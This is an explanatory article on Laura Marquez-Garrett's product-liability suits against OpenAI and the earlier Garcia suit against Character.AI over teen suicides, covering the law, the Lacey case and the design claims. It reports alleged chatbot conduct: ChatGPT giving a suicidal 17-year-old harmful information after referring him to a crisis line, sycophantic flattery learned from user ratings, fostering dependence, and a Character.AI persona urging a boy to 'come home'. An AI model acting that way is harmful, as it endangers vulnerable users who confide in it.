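# Laura Marquez-Garrett's lawsuits against OpenAI over chatbot suicides: the March 2026 Wired profile and the cases behind it

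## The Wired profile, the lawyer and the law they use

Laura Marquez-Garrett is an American lawyer who represents families suing OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, over suicides that followed conversations with it. Marquez-Garrett works at the Social Media Victims Law Center, a private firm that became known for suing Instagram, Snapchat and similar services on behalf of children. In the autumn of 2025, Marquez-Garrett and the firm's founder, Matthew Bergman, filed seven suits against OpenAI. By December 2026, a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco included 33 suits over ChatGPT. No jury has decided any of them, so the families' account of what the chatbot did remains an allegation.

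On 19 March 2026, Wired published a profile of Marquez-Garrett titled "The Fight to Hold AI Companies Accountable for Children's Deaths". It centers on the case of Amaurie Lacey, who died at 17 and whose father, Cedric Lacey, is suing OpenAI. Marquez-Garrett mainly argues that a chatbot is a manufactured product and that its maker should be held responsible for a dangerous design, much as a carmaker would be. The profile draws on Carrie Goldberg, a New York lawyer who had tried this argument against a dating app years earlier, for the argument's history. The Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism about AI, supported the article with a grant.

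OpenAI responded to Wired by pointing to a blog post and did not address the specific allegations, so the profile relies mostly on the plaintiffs' account. The company was hardly more specific four months later, when the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026) quoted a spokesperson who called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking situations" and said OpenAI had kept improving how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people toward real-world support.

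Some summaries of the profile name the wrong lawyer. *Lawyer Files Wave of Lawsuits Against AI Chatbot Makers Over Teen Deaths* (2026), which appeared on the same day with an image from Wired, focuses on Bergman and does not mention Marquez-Garrett in its headline, subheading or opening points. The firm's own notice, the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Laura Marquez-Garrett Featured in WIRED* (2026), confirms that the magazine profiled her.

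Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour. In the UK the Samaritans answer on 116 123.

### The lawyer and the two organisations

Marquez-Garrett was previously a corporate litigator. Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center in 2021, previously worked on asbestos cases, in which lawyers bring many individual injury claims against a few manufacturers and search company files for proof that managers knew of the danger. The firm took the same approach to social media. Wired describes Marquez-Garrett's tattoo, which has one ray for each of 296 dead children.

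The firm says its two lawyers had a part in more than 1,500 of the more than 3,000 suits that families and others filed in five years against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, or about half. Sunil (2026), in *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, reported a larger total, with more than 3,300 suits in California's state courts and around 2,400 more in a federal court there. By that count, the firm's share is closer to a quarter. Either way, the firm is one of the largest in the field, and it had years of practice with this kind of claim before it sued OpenAI.

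Its partner in the OpenAI suits is Tech Justice Law, formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, an organisation that brings lawsuits to change how technology companies behave. Its founder and executive director, Meetali Jain, took on the first of the chatbot death cases in 2024, for Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used Character.AI before his death. The organisation also lobbies, and its *Ensuring AI Safety* records that Jain, a colleague and Garcia testified together before a Georgia state Senate committee in October 2025.

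Jain told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that about 250 people, roughly 80% of them men, had contacted the organisation since May 2024 about harms they attribute to chatbots, including suicide, self-harm, dependency and delusions. Because these people were looking for a lawyer, the figures are weak evidence of how common such harm is among all users. Jain calls chatbots "social media on steroids", meaning that the harm in the cases the organisation sees is more severe and comes sooner than with social media.

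The families have made the same connection. The Star's *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety* (2026) describes how parents who blame social media for a child's death have joined parents who blame a chatbot, in Congress, in state legislatures and outside a Los Angeles courthouse.

### Product liability in brief

Product liability law holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. A plaintiff can plead it as negligence or as strict liability. For negligence, the plaintiff has to prove that the company failed to take the care a reasonable company would have taken. Under strict liability, the company is liable if the product was defective and the defect caused the injury, however careful the company was.

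California's Supreme Court adopted strict liability in 1963, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and struck the man using it. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that the costs of such injuries should be "borne by the manufacturers that put such products on the market". SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for extending the doctrine to social media, explains the reasoning. Buyers cannot inspect the product or protect themselves, while the manufacturer can foresee dangers and design them out, and is more likely to do so if it has to pay for the injuries.

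The law recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a fault in one unit, such as a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack.
- A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so that every unit carries it.
- Failure to warn means that the maker did not tell users of a danger it knew or should have known about.

The chatbot suits rest on design and warning, since nobody contends that one teenager's copy of ChatGPT differed from everyone else's.

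California juries can judge a design by whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or by weighing the design's risks against its benefits. The second test includes whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. Under that test, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks, which helps plaintiffs. But OpenAI can point to many benefits, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for ordinary tasks. Much then depends on whether the jury weighs ChatGPT as a whole or one feature of it.

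Both negligence and strict liability also require proof that the company's conduct or product caused the harm (causation). The conduct or product need not be the only cause. In California, it must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm.

Strict liability applies only to products. A person who is hurt by a service, such as bad advice from an accountant or a botched haircut, normally has to prove carelessness. The traditional reason is that a service is performed anew for each customer, with no production line to correct, whereas a factory sells thousands of identical objects to strangers. Software resembles both. OpenAI releases one model to everybody, as a manufacturer would, but users don't receive a physical object, and each gets different words.

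Courts have long had difficulty applying product liability law to words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia. The federal appeals court for the western states refused to treat the book's contents as a product, because product liability law concerns the tangible world. It suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be different. Technology companies have cited the ruling on the book's contents ever since, but a chatbot falls somewhere between the two categories because it is software whose output is text.

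### Tobacco, asbestos and the Ford Pinto

The profile explains the lawsuits through three older fights over dangerous products. Each comparison catches something, and each goes wrong at a different point.

Tobacco is the comparison that plaintiffs' lawyers use most. Cigarette companies knew that their product was addictive and harmful, denied it in public and courted young customers. The comparison works where internal documents show that a technology company saw a danger and released the product anyway. It works less well on the science. Epidemiologists could show that smokers developed lung cancer at many times the rate of non-smokers, but no evidence of that strength links chatbots to suicide. Cigarettes also had few benefits to weigh in a risk-benefit test. Smokers who sued individually lost for about forty years, largely because juries held them responsible for choosing to smoke. State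 governments forced the large settlement of 1998.

Bergman's old field was asbestos litigation, which was mainly about manufacturers who knew that the dust was killing workers and did not warn them. Causation is harder to prove in the chatbot cases. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that is rare in people who were never exposed to the fibre, so the diagnosis itself is strong evidence of the cause. Suicide usually has several causes at once, and nothing comparable points to one of them. But the chatbot plaintiffs can identify the product more easily. A retired shipyard worker might struggle to establish whose insulation he had breathed in 1958, while a family with the chat log, the stored text of a user's conversations, knows which product was used, on which days, and exactly what was said.

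The Ford Pinto was a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and burn when another car hit it from behind. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California jury heard that Ford knew of the weakness from crash tests and could have fixed it for a few dollars a car. Of the three cases, this is the closest to a design defect claim against OpenAI, because it involved a known flaw and an inexpensive fix that the maker did not adopt. However, the Pinto's flaw was in an identifiable part that every car shared, while a language model's replies vary between conversations and no single part produces the harmful one. A suicide also involves the person's own act, which a defendant will say breaks the chain of causation, whereas a Pinto's driver did nothing to cause the fire. But OpenAI would find it harder than Ford to argue that a safer design was out of reach, because it can change ChatGPT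 for every user in a day, while Ford would have had to recall the cars one by one.

### Earlier claims against online services

Goldberg's account of how courts received such claims begins with a lawsuit Goldberg filed in 2017 against the dating app Grindr on behalf of Matthew Herrick. Herrick's former boyfriend had set up false profiles in his name and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. Goldberg argued that Grindr had released a defective product that had no working way to shut out an abusive user. The courts dismissed the case under Section 230, the 1996 US statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. They reasoned that the harm came from what the ex-boyfriend posted, and that calling the app a product did not change that.

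Courts later began to let such claims proceed. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two young men who died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court allowed the case because the parents were suing Snap for designing the filter, not for anything another person had published. A year later, a federal judge in Oregon allowed Goldberg's suit against Omegle, a site that paired strangers for video chats and had matched an 11-year-old girl with a man who went on to abuse her. The judge reasoned that Omegle could have kept children and adults apart without reviewing any messages. The site closed in 2023 as part of a settlement.

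Plaintiffs' lawyers concluded from these cases that they should base their claims on a platform's design, not its content. When the many social media suits reached the courts, two judges in California applied this idea differently. In October 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the state cases in Los Angeles, ruled that social media platforms are not "products" under product liability law, but let the negligence claims go ahead. The federal judge in charge of the parallel cases considered each feature separately rather than the platform as a whole. According to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, the judge found that many functions, including age verification, could count as products, but that the First Amendment barred claims about when and how a platform publishes other people's material, including the timing of notifications.

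### The social media trial of 2026

The first of the Los Angeles cases went to trial in February 2026 and ended six days after the Wired profile appeared. It was a bellwether, a test case that lawyers on both sides use to gauge how juries respond and what the remaining suits are worth. The plaintiff, K.G.M. in court papers and Kaley in the courtroom, was a 20-year-old from Chico, California, who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Kaley's lawyers, led by Mark Lanier, argued that endless scrolling, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters had been built to hook children. They showed the jury internal Meta documents, including one with the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens."

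The defence focused on causation. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the companies pointed to medical records describing emotional and physical abuse at home, and noted that Kaley's therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. They also argued that no science shows that social media causes mental illness. The jury only had to find that the apps were a substantial factor in Kaley's troubles, not that they had created them.

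On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million. Half was compensation, of which Meta owed 70% and Google 30%. The other half was punitive damages, which Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) breaks down as $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The sum is trivial for companies of that size, and Lanier admitted he had expected more. The news reports don't mention Marquez-Garrett helping to present the case, but a photograph in Bloomberg Government's *Verdict Shows Risk Facing Social Media Firms* (2026) shows her outside the courthouse with bereaved families when the verdict came.

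The jury found that the companies had been negligent in designing and running their platforms and had failed to warn of the risks. Michigan Public slightly overstated this when it called the verdict the first time a jury had found that social media apps should be treated as defective products. Kuhl's 2023 ruling had kept strict liability out of the trial. Within a week of winning, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked Kuhl to let them bring strict liability claims for a Florida minor in a later trial. Daily Journal's *Social media plaintiff's counsel make 2nd try at strict liability claim* (2026) reports that the judge heard argument on 30 March and reserved the decision. The verdict is good evidence that a jury will blame a design for psychological harm, even with evidence of an unhappy home, but it doesn't show whether software is a product.

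Meta and Google asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside. Meta argued that the plaintiff had been addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Kuhl refused on 9 June. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) gives two of the grounds: Section 230 does not address a company's own design choices, and the court had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes Kuhl as writing that the plaintiff's harms "flowed directly from that design architecture", meaning YouTube's.

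The social media cases and the ChatGPT cases differ over the instruction to ignore content. A family suing OpenAI can hardly ask a jury to disregard what the chatbot wrote, because those messages are central to the complaint. Section 230 is a weaker defense for OpenAI than for Meta, because it covers material that someone else supplied, and ChatGPT composes its own replies. The argument therefore shifts to whether those replies are protected speech and whether a sentence can be a design defect. The K.G.M. jury had no reason to consider either question.

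In *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*, the Social Media Victims Law Center hailed the June ruling as a "Big Tobacco moment" that undermines Section 230. The ruling came from one trial judge, however, and binds no other court. Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to News Radio 610's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026), and Meta has said it expects to win.

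Meanwhile, the companies have been settling to avoid more verdicts. The second Los Angeles trial was to combine the claims of two teenagers, S.J. from Illinois and K.D.B. from Mississippi, who blamed heavy social media use for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled. Meta settled on 30 October, during jury selection, and Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on 2 November. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that the terms are confidential.

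The larger sums have gone to governments, as they did with tobacco. In August 2026 Meta settled with 48 states, ending a federal trial in Oakland. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) puts the deal at $17 billion in one place and at up to $18 billion in another. New Mexico, which had already won $375 million from a jury in March, stayed out. In early August the judge there had ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to change its platforms, with a monthly time limit for users under 18 and restrictions on AI chatbots.

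## Lacey v. OpenAI: the case at the centre of the profile

Amaurie Lacey was 17 and lived in Calhoun, Georgia. His family knew he used ChatGPT and thought it was for schoolwork. According to his father's lawyers, he had also begun telling it about his depression and suicidal thoughts. They say he last talked to it on 1 June 2025 and died that night. Tech Justice Law's case page, *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, gives the date of death as 2 June, which fits if he died after midnight.

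His sister found the last conversation, which ChatGPT had titled "Joking and Support". Their father, Cedric Lacey, looked for a lawyer and found Marquez-Garrett. On 6 November 2025 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco, where the company has its headquarters, under case number CGC-25-630808. The same lawyers filed six other suits against OpenAI that day.

Lacey is suing three OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Amended Complaint* (2026) explains this choice of defendants in one of the other six suits, which the same lawyers brought for the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texas graduate. According to the complaint, OpenAI, Inc. is the nonprofit parent responsible for the safety mission, OpenAI OpCo built and sold ChatGPT, and OpenAI Holdings owns the technology. Altman allegedly bypassed safety procedures to speed up the launch of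 GPT-4o, the model that the plaintiffs call defective. A chief executive isn't personally liable for everything a company does, so Lacey would have to show what Altman himself decided or directed.

The seven complaints share much of their text. Ortutay (2025), in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*, quoted the Lacey complaint as calling the death "neither an accident nor a coincidence" and blaming a decision to cut safety testing short. The Shamblin complaint contains the same sentence with a different name. It also denies that the tragedy was "a glitch or an unforeseen edge case", as does Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Allan Brooks, a Canadian who survived. Lawyers often reuse text when they sue one company over one product, and here the case against OpenAI's conduct is largely common to all seven complaints. The part specific to Amaurie is fairly short.

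### The surviving conversation

Amaurie opened four chats with ChatGPT on 1 June, the last at 4:18 p.m., according to a press release from the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025). That last chat was one of the few that remained, and the complaint says he probably deleted earlier ones. In the log, which Wired saw, ChatGPT first suggested that Amaurie talk to someone and gave him the number of the 988 crisis line. It later supplied information that he could use to harm himself.

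The lawyers' press release doesn't mention the crisis line. The lawyers say ChatGPT offered to be "someone in your corner" when it should have encouraged Amaurie to confide in family or friends, or ended the conversation. That may be accurate for other messages, but it is an incomplete account of the final chat.

The omission is a little odd, because the crisis-line message arguably helps the family. It suggests that ChatGPT had detected signs of danger before it gave the harmful reply, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that nothing in the conversation pointed to suicide. OpenAI can answer that a responsible company's product should direct a distressed user to a crisis line, but the order of the messages favours the family, because ChatGPT gave the harmful information after the referral.

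The lawyers stress that the AI titled a conversation that preceded a death "Joking and Support". But ChatGPT normally generates a title from the opening messages, so the title is weak evidence of how the software interpreted what came later.

Only some of the allegations rest on this log.

| Allegation | Support so far | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gave Amaurie harmful information on 1 June | The surviving log, which Wired saw | The log itself, unless OpenAI disputes that it is complete |
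| No alert reached a human being | The lawyers' account | OpenAI's safety flags and review records |
| Amaurie became dependent on ChatGPT over several weeks | The lawyers' account of how he withdrew from people and activities | Deleted chats, and data on how often and how long he used ChatGPT |
| Memory helped ChatGPT win his trust | A general description of the feature | The saved memories and settings in his account |

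The deleted chats may still exist. OpenAI normally erases a deleted conversation within 30 days. But on 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have erased, and that duty lasted until late September. The order probably covers conversations that Amaurie deleted in the last weeks of his life. OpenAI stored the material separately for the copyright case, so Lacey's lawyers would have to seek it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records.

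ChatGPT's memory feature may also have left evidence. In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT kept a list of saved facts about a user, and for paying users it could also draw more widely on past chats. Free users only began to get a version of the wider feature on 3 June, after Amaurie's death, so what ChatGPT could recall about him depended partly on whether he had a paid account. Deleting a chat did not delete the facts saved from it, so a list of saved memories might have survived even if the chats were deleted. The list would show what ChatGPT kept about Amaurie, but not how it used those details with him.

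Recovering the missing chats carries some risk for the family. The chats could document the weeks of dependence that the lawyers describe, but they could also contain many more referrals to help. OpenAI cites such referrals in its defence against the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claim that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

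### The design theory

All seven suits blame the design of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. A week after filing them, the lawyers petitioned to bring the cases before one judge. Their memorandum, part of the file in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists five features that they say made users psychologically dependent:

- Memory, which stored intimate personal details.
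- A human-like manner that imitated empathy.
- Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them.
- Prompts to keep the conversation going.
- Availability at any hour, which let ChatGPT take the place of other people.

The lawyers argue that these features are dangerous in combination, although none is dangerous by itself. A diary also holds secrets, and a crisis line is also always open. Memory lets ChatGPT refer to a user's troubles as a friend would, and its human-like manner makes this feel like concern. Because it is sycophantic, it tends to accept a despairing view of the world that a real friend might dispute. The conversation has no natural end, because each reply can invite another and ChatGPT is always available. A teenager may then confide in ChatGPT and stop confiding in people who could notice the danger and act on it.

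The memorandum attributes Amaurie's death to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder", along with suicidal thoughts. The lawyers use the phrase about delusions for all eight people in the petition, including Adam Raine. It fits Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Nothing in the lawyers' press release or on their case page suggests that Amaurie had delusions. Both describe a depressed boy who became attached to a chatbot, and the lawyers would do better to argue that instead.

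The excerpts the lawyers have quoted from Amaurie's chats show two of the five features. ChatGPT wrote to him in a warm, informal voice, and it ended one of its harmful replies by offering more help. The lawyers treat such offers as a device to prolong use. But ChatGPT also asked about his situation when it made this offer, so it could equally have been a clumsy attempt to find out whether he was at risk.

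The best evidence that ChatGPT's manner changed comes from Shamblin, who used it for almost two years and left a long record. When he asked in November 2023 how it was going, ChatGPT replied that it was a computer program and had no feelings. In January 2024, when he mentioned that he struggled with overthinking, it encouraged him to see a therapist. By December 2024 it was answering his greetings in slang, with a nickname for him. The January exchange took place before GPT-4o existed, so the plaintiffs can present the older ChatGPT as a safer design that OpenAI had already built and sold. The comparison is imperfect because Shamblin's own messages had also become more slangy, and chatbots tend to copy a user's style. There is no comparable public record for Amaurie, so his father's case has to rely on Shamblin's for this part of the argument.

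The press release's claim that earlier versions of ChatGPT lacked the features at issue in the suits is only partly right. OpenAI began testing Memory in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out, and ChatGPT had been available around the clock since 2022. GPT-4o may have changed the chatbot's manner, its sycophancy, and the number of people who used all five features at once.

#### The shortened safety testing

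The lawyers allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o ahead of Google's Gemini, and that leading safety researchers resigned in protest. The Washington Post had reported the one-week test in July 2024. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners on safety, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for employees.

The connection between that week and Amaurie's death is loose. OpenAI's published account of its pre-launch risk tests covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. A longer round of the same tests might have missed the risk to a suicidal teenager. The lawyers would need documents showing that OpenAI planned tests of emotional dependence or self-harm and then dropped them, or that managers rejected a proposal for such tests.

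A year also passed between the launch and the death, and OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly in that time. A hurried launch in May 2024 does not prove that the version running in June 2025 was defective, but OpenAI can't easily blame a defect in that version on lack of time.

In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, published about ten months before Amaurie died, OpenAI discussed the possibility that users would form social relationships with the model and need less human contact. The company noted that storing details about a user and bringing them up in conversation made for a compelling product but could also lead to over-reliance. This is close to the lawyers' theory of Memory. OpenAI presented it as a subject for further study and did not say that it had seen users come to harm.

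#### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more flattering. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The reversal came less than three weeks after Adam Raine's death, according to an article on the website of Edelson, the law firm that represents his parents.

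OpenAI explained the mistake in two posts. It had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the other results looked good and OpenAI went ahead with the release. It had no pre-release test that specifically measured sycophancy. The company accepted that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including over mental health and emotional over-reliance. It added that Memory could worsen the effects in some cases, although it had no evidence that Memory did so generally.

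These posts support the lawyers on several points. By early May 2025 OpenAI knew that its training methods could produce a sycophantic model and why this might be dangerous for some users, and it had shown that it could change ChatGPT's behaviour for everyone within days. California generally bars plaintiffs from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, but OpenAI made this change before Amaurie's death, so the rule shouldn't stop his father from using it as evidence.

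However, the withdrawal doesn't show that Amaurie was using a defective version. OpenAI had withdrawn the worst update by the end of April, a month before his last conversation. He may have used ChatGPT during the few days in April when that update was live, and the version OpenAI restored may still have been too sycophantic, as the lawyers maintain, but the surviving chat can't establish either. It also isn't clear that sycophancy caused the harmful reply, since a model can give dangerous information in a neutral tone.

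The lawyers also allege that OpenAI could detect dangerous conversations, interrupt them, direct users to crisis services and flag messages for human review, but chose not to switch these safeguards on. This is too broad in Amaurie's case, since ChatGPT did direct him to a crisis service. The log fits much better with a narrower complaint that the safeguard operated once and then failed for the rest of the conversation.

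### The claims

The petition lists strict liability, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death, and describes the suit as a wrongful death and survivorship action. The strict liability and negligence claims overlap heavily, but pleading both protects the family if the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, as Judge Kuhl did for social media.

For the design defect claim, Lacey has to show that the five features made ChatGPT defective and were a substantial factor in Amaurie's death. He may do better with the narrower argument that an ordinary parent would expect a homework assistant not to supply harmful information just after giving a 17-year-old a crisis number. That argument works under both the consumer-expectations test and the test in which a jury weighs risks against benefits. The safer alternative would be to end the conversation, or to keep refusing, once signs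 of suicidal intent appear, and ordinary users would lose very little. Because this argument relies only on the last chat, it would stand even if the lawyers never recover the others.

OpenAI could argue misuse. In Adam Raine's case, the company said that the boy's misuse of the platform caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). But California holds a maker responsible for misuses it could reasonably foresee. In their memorandum, the lawyers cite survey evidence that twice as many teenagers were using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 as in the year before, and they accuse OpenAI of distributing the product in schools. A company with that many teenage users can expect that some will be suicidal and that some will not be candid about why they are asking a question.

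To win on strict liability for failure to warn, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI knew of a risk, or that the scientific knowledge of the time could have revealed it. They must also show that ordinary users were unlikely to recognise the risk and that OpenAI gave no adequate warning. The complaints say that it gave none. OpenAI's 2024 report on GPT-4o is useful evidence that the company knew of the risk, and it is a poor substitute for a warning because few customers read it. It is harder to show that a warning would have changed anything. Shamblin's parents say that he would never have started using ChatGPT if he had known the truth, but that is hard to test. Lacey can argue more believably that a warning would have changed what he himself did. A father who thinks that his son is getting help with homework has no reason to check the conversations, and a clear warning to parents might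 have given him one.

The two negligence claims cover the same issues as the strict liability claims but focus on OpenAI's conduct. The jury would ask whether a reasonably careful company would have designed, tested and released ChatGPT in this way, and whether it would have warned users. The one-week test, internal emails and the warnings that OpenAI allegedly received from its own staff therefore matter much more here than under strict liability. Lacey's lawyers haven't yet made public any such documents specific to this case, and they may not be able to until discovery.

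Negligence per se would make it easier for the family to prove carelessness. Under California law, breaking a safety statute creates a presumption of carelessness if the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the injured person belonged to the group it protects. OpenAI could then try to rebut the presumption. The lawyers rely on section 401(a) of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. The petition presents this as a form of negligence, while Tech Justice Law lists aiding and encouraging suicide as a separate claim. The last two conditions are easy to meet because the statute exists to prevent deaths like Amaurie's, but it is harder to show that anyone broke it.

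The word "deliberately" is a problem for the plaintiffs' lawyers. ChatGPT can't commit a felony, so they have to show that OpenAI had the intention. In the Shamblin case, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they allege that OpenAI aided suicide by designing ChatGPT to act as an unlicensed therapist, stay engaged with suicidal users and validate their thinking. Their argument conflates two intentions, since a company can deliberately build a product that keeps people talking without meaning to help any of them die.

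A California appeals court faced a similar problem in *McCollum v. CBS* (1988). The parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music sued the singer and the record company, citing the same section. The court rejected the claim, partly because the defendants had not directed the songs at that listener intending him to die. Lacey's facts are stronger in that ChatGPT wrote its replies to one boy in answer to his messages, while a song goes out to everyone. But the claim faces the same obstacle on intention. It looks like the weakest of the claims, though losing it would leave the ordinary negligence claim intact.

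California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The suit alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a safe tool while designing it to create dependence and hiding the risk. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, and can win only the return of what was lost and a court order. Shamblin's monthly subscription would count as a loss, but Lacey would have to identify something similar. The claim therefore adds little to the damages, and is worth bringing mainly because it allows a judge to order changes in how OpenAI does business.

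If one of the other claims against OpenAI succeeds, the wrongful death and survivorship claims determine who may recover damages and for what. The wrongful death claim belongs to Cedric Lacey and covers his own losses, including his son's companionship and support and the cost of the funeral, but California doesn't compensate a parent for grief itself. The survivorship claim is the one Amaurie could have brought if he had lived, and his father pursues it as his successor. It covers what Amaurie suffered before he died, under a temporary California rule that was in force when Lacey sued. Any punitive damages would also come through this claim, and would require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. For a corporation, that evidence must implicate senior managers, which is another reason to put Altman's decisions at the centre of the complaint.

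### What the family wants and how OpenAI has replied

Lacey is asking for money and court orders. The lawyers have named no sum, and California doesn't let plaintiffs state one in a complaint over a death. The Shamblin and Brooks complaints both ask the court to compel reasonable safeguards for users of AI products, particularly ChatGPT. Shamblin's parents want ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide automatically and OpenAI to notify an emergency contact when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. They also want safety warnings in the company's marketing. The first measure would have ended Amaurie's last conversation before the harmful reply, at least if ChatGPT's own crisis-line message had triggered it. The second could have alerted his father when nobody at home knew Amaurie was suicidal. But some people would stop talking about suicide to a chatbot that ended the conversation or contacted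 their parents, and a few of them might have nobody else to tell. OpenAI has also added protections for teenagers since Amaurie died, so a judge may find that part of the request out of date.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have filed a detailed answer to Lacey's allegations. When the seven suits were filed, it expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing them, Ortutay reported. It then supported the lawyers' petition to combine the cases. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted the petition and suspended all the cases until a new judge took charge. His order also blocked further challenges to the complaints in the meantime, including demurrers (requests to dismiss a claim because it fails in law even if every alleged fact is true).

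## Garcia v. Character Technologies: the first suit and the ruling it produced

Before Judge Murphy put the San Francisco cases on hold, a federal judge in Florida had ruled on several of the questions they raise, in a case about a different chatbot. Megan Garcia, herself a lawyer, sued the makers of Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Character.AI is an app on which people talk to invented characters, including imitations of fictional heroes and celebrities. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* describes the case as the first wrongful death suit against a chatbot company. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represented the family, a year before they sued OpenAI together.

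Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the app. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her core claims were for product liability, negligence and wrongful death, which Cedric Lacey also brought later. She added claims under Florida law for deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

### Sewell's conversations

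Judge Anne Conway's *Order* (2025), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises the conversations as Garcia's complaint presented them. The defendants had asked Conway to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the summary contains no findings of fact.

Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, especially one imitating Daenerys Targaryen. The excerpts include romantic and sexual role-play, and a message in which the Daenerys character asked him to stay faithful and take no interest in other women. He also talked to a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version and wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the Daenerys character.

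Over the following months he spent more time alone in his bedroom, left the school basketball team and did worse in class. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. He found it five days later and told the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. The character urged him to come, and he died shortly afterwards.

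Nobody mentions death in that last exchange, and someone who read only those lines might take them for a romance scene. Garcia's interpretation depends on earlier conversations. According to Tech Justice Law, Sewell had told a character about suicidal thoughts, and the app repeatedly returned to the subject when it should have activated safeguards.

Sewell's record covers months of growing attachment, which supports the theory that a human-like chatbot can displace real people. Amaurie Lacey's surviving chat shows little of that, but it allegedly contains harmful information that ChatGPT gave him on the day he died, so the chain of causation is shorter. Character.AI could have argued that Sewell's diagnosis or the loss of his phone explained his death better than the app. Garcia could have replied that the app had caused the troubles the therapist was treating, and that the therapist didn't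 know the most important fact.

### Why Google was a defendant

Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, an early chatbot model. According to the complaint, they wanted to release it in 2021 and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's words. The two engineers left Google in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later.

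In May 2023 Google began supplying the app's computing power in return for a note it could convert into shares. On 2 August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its language model. Google also rehired both founders and several key employees.

Garcia used the licensing deal as evidence of how close the two companies were. She alleged that the founders had set up the startup to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, and that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". The deal cannot have contributed to Sewell's death, because he died five months before it.

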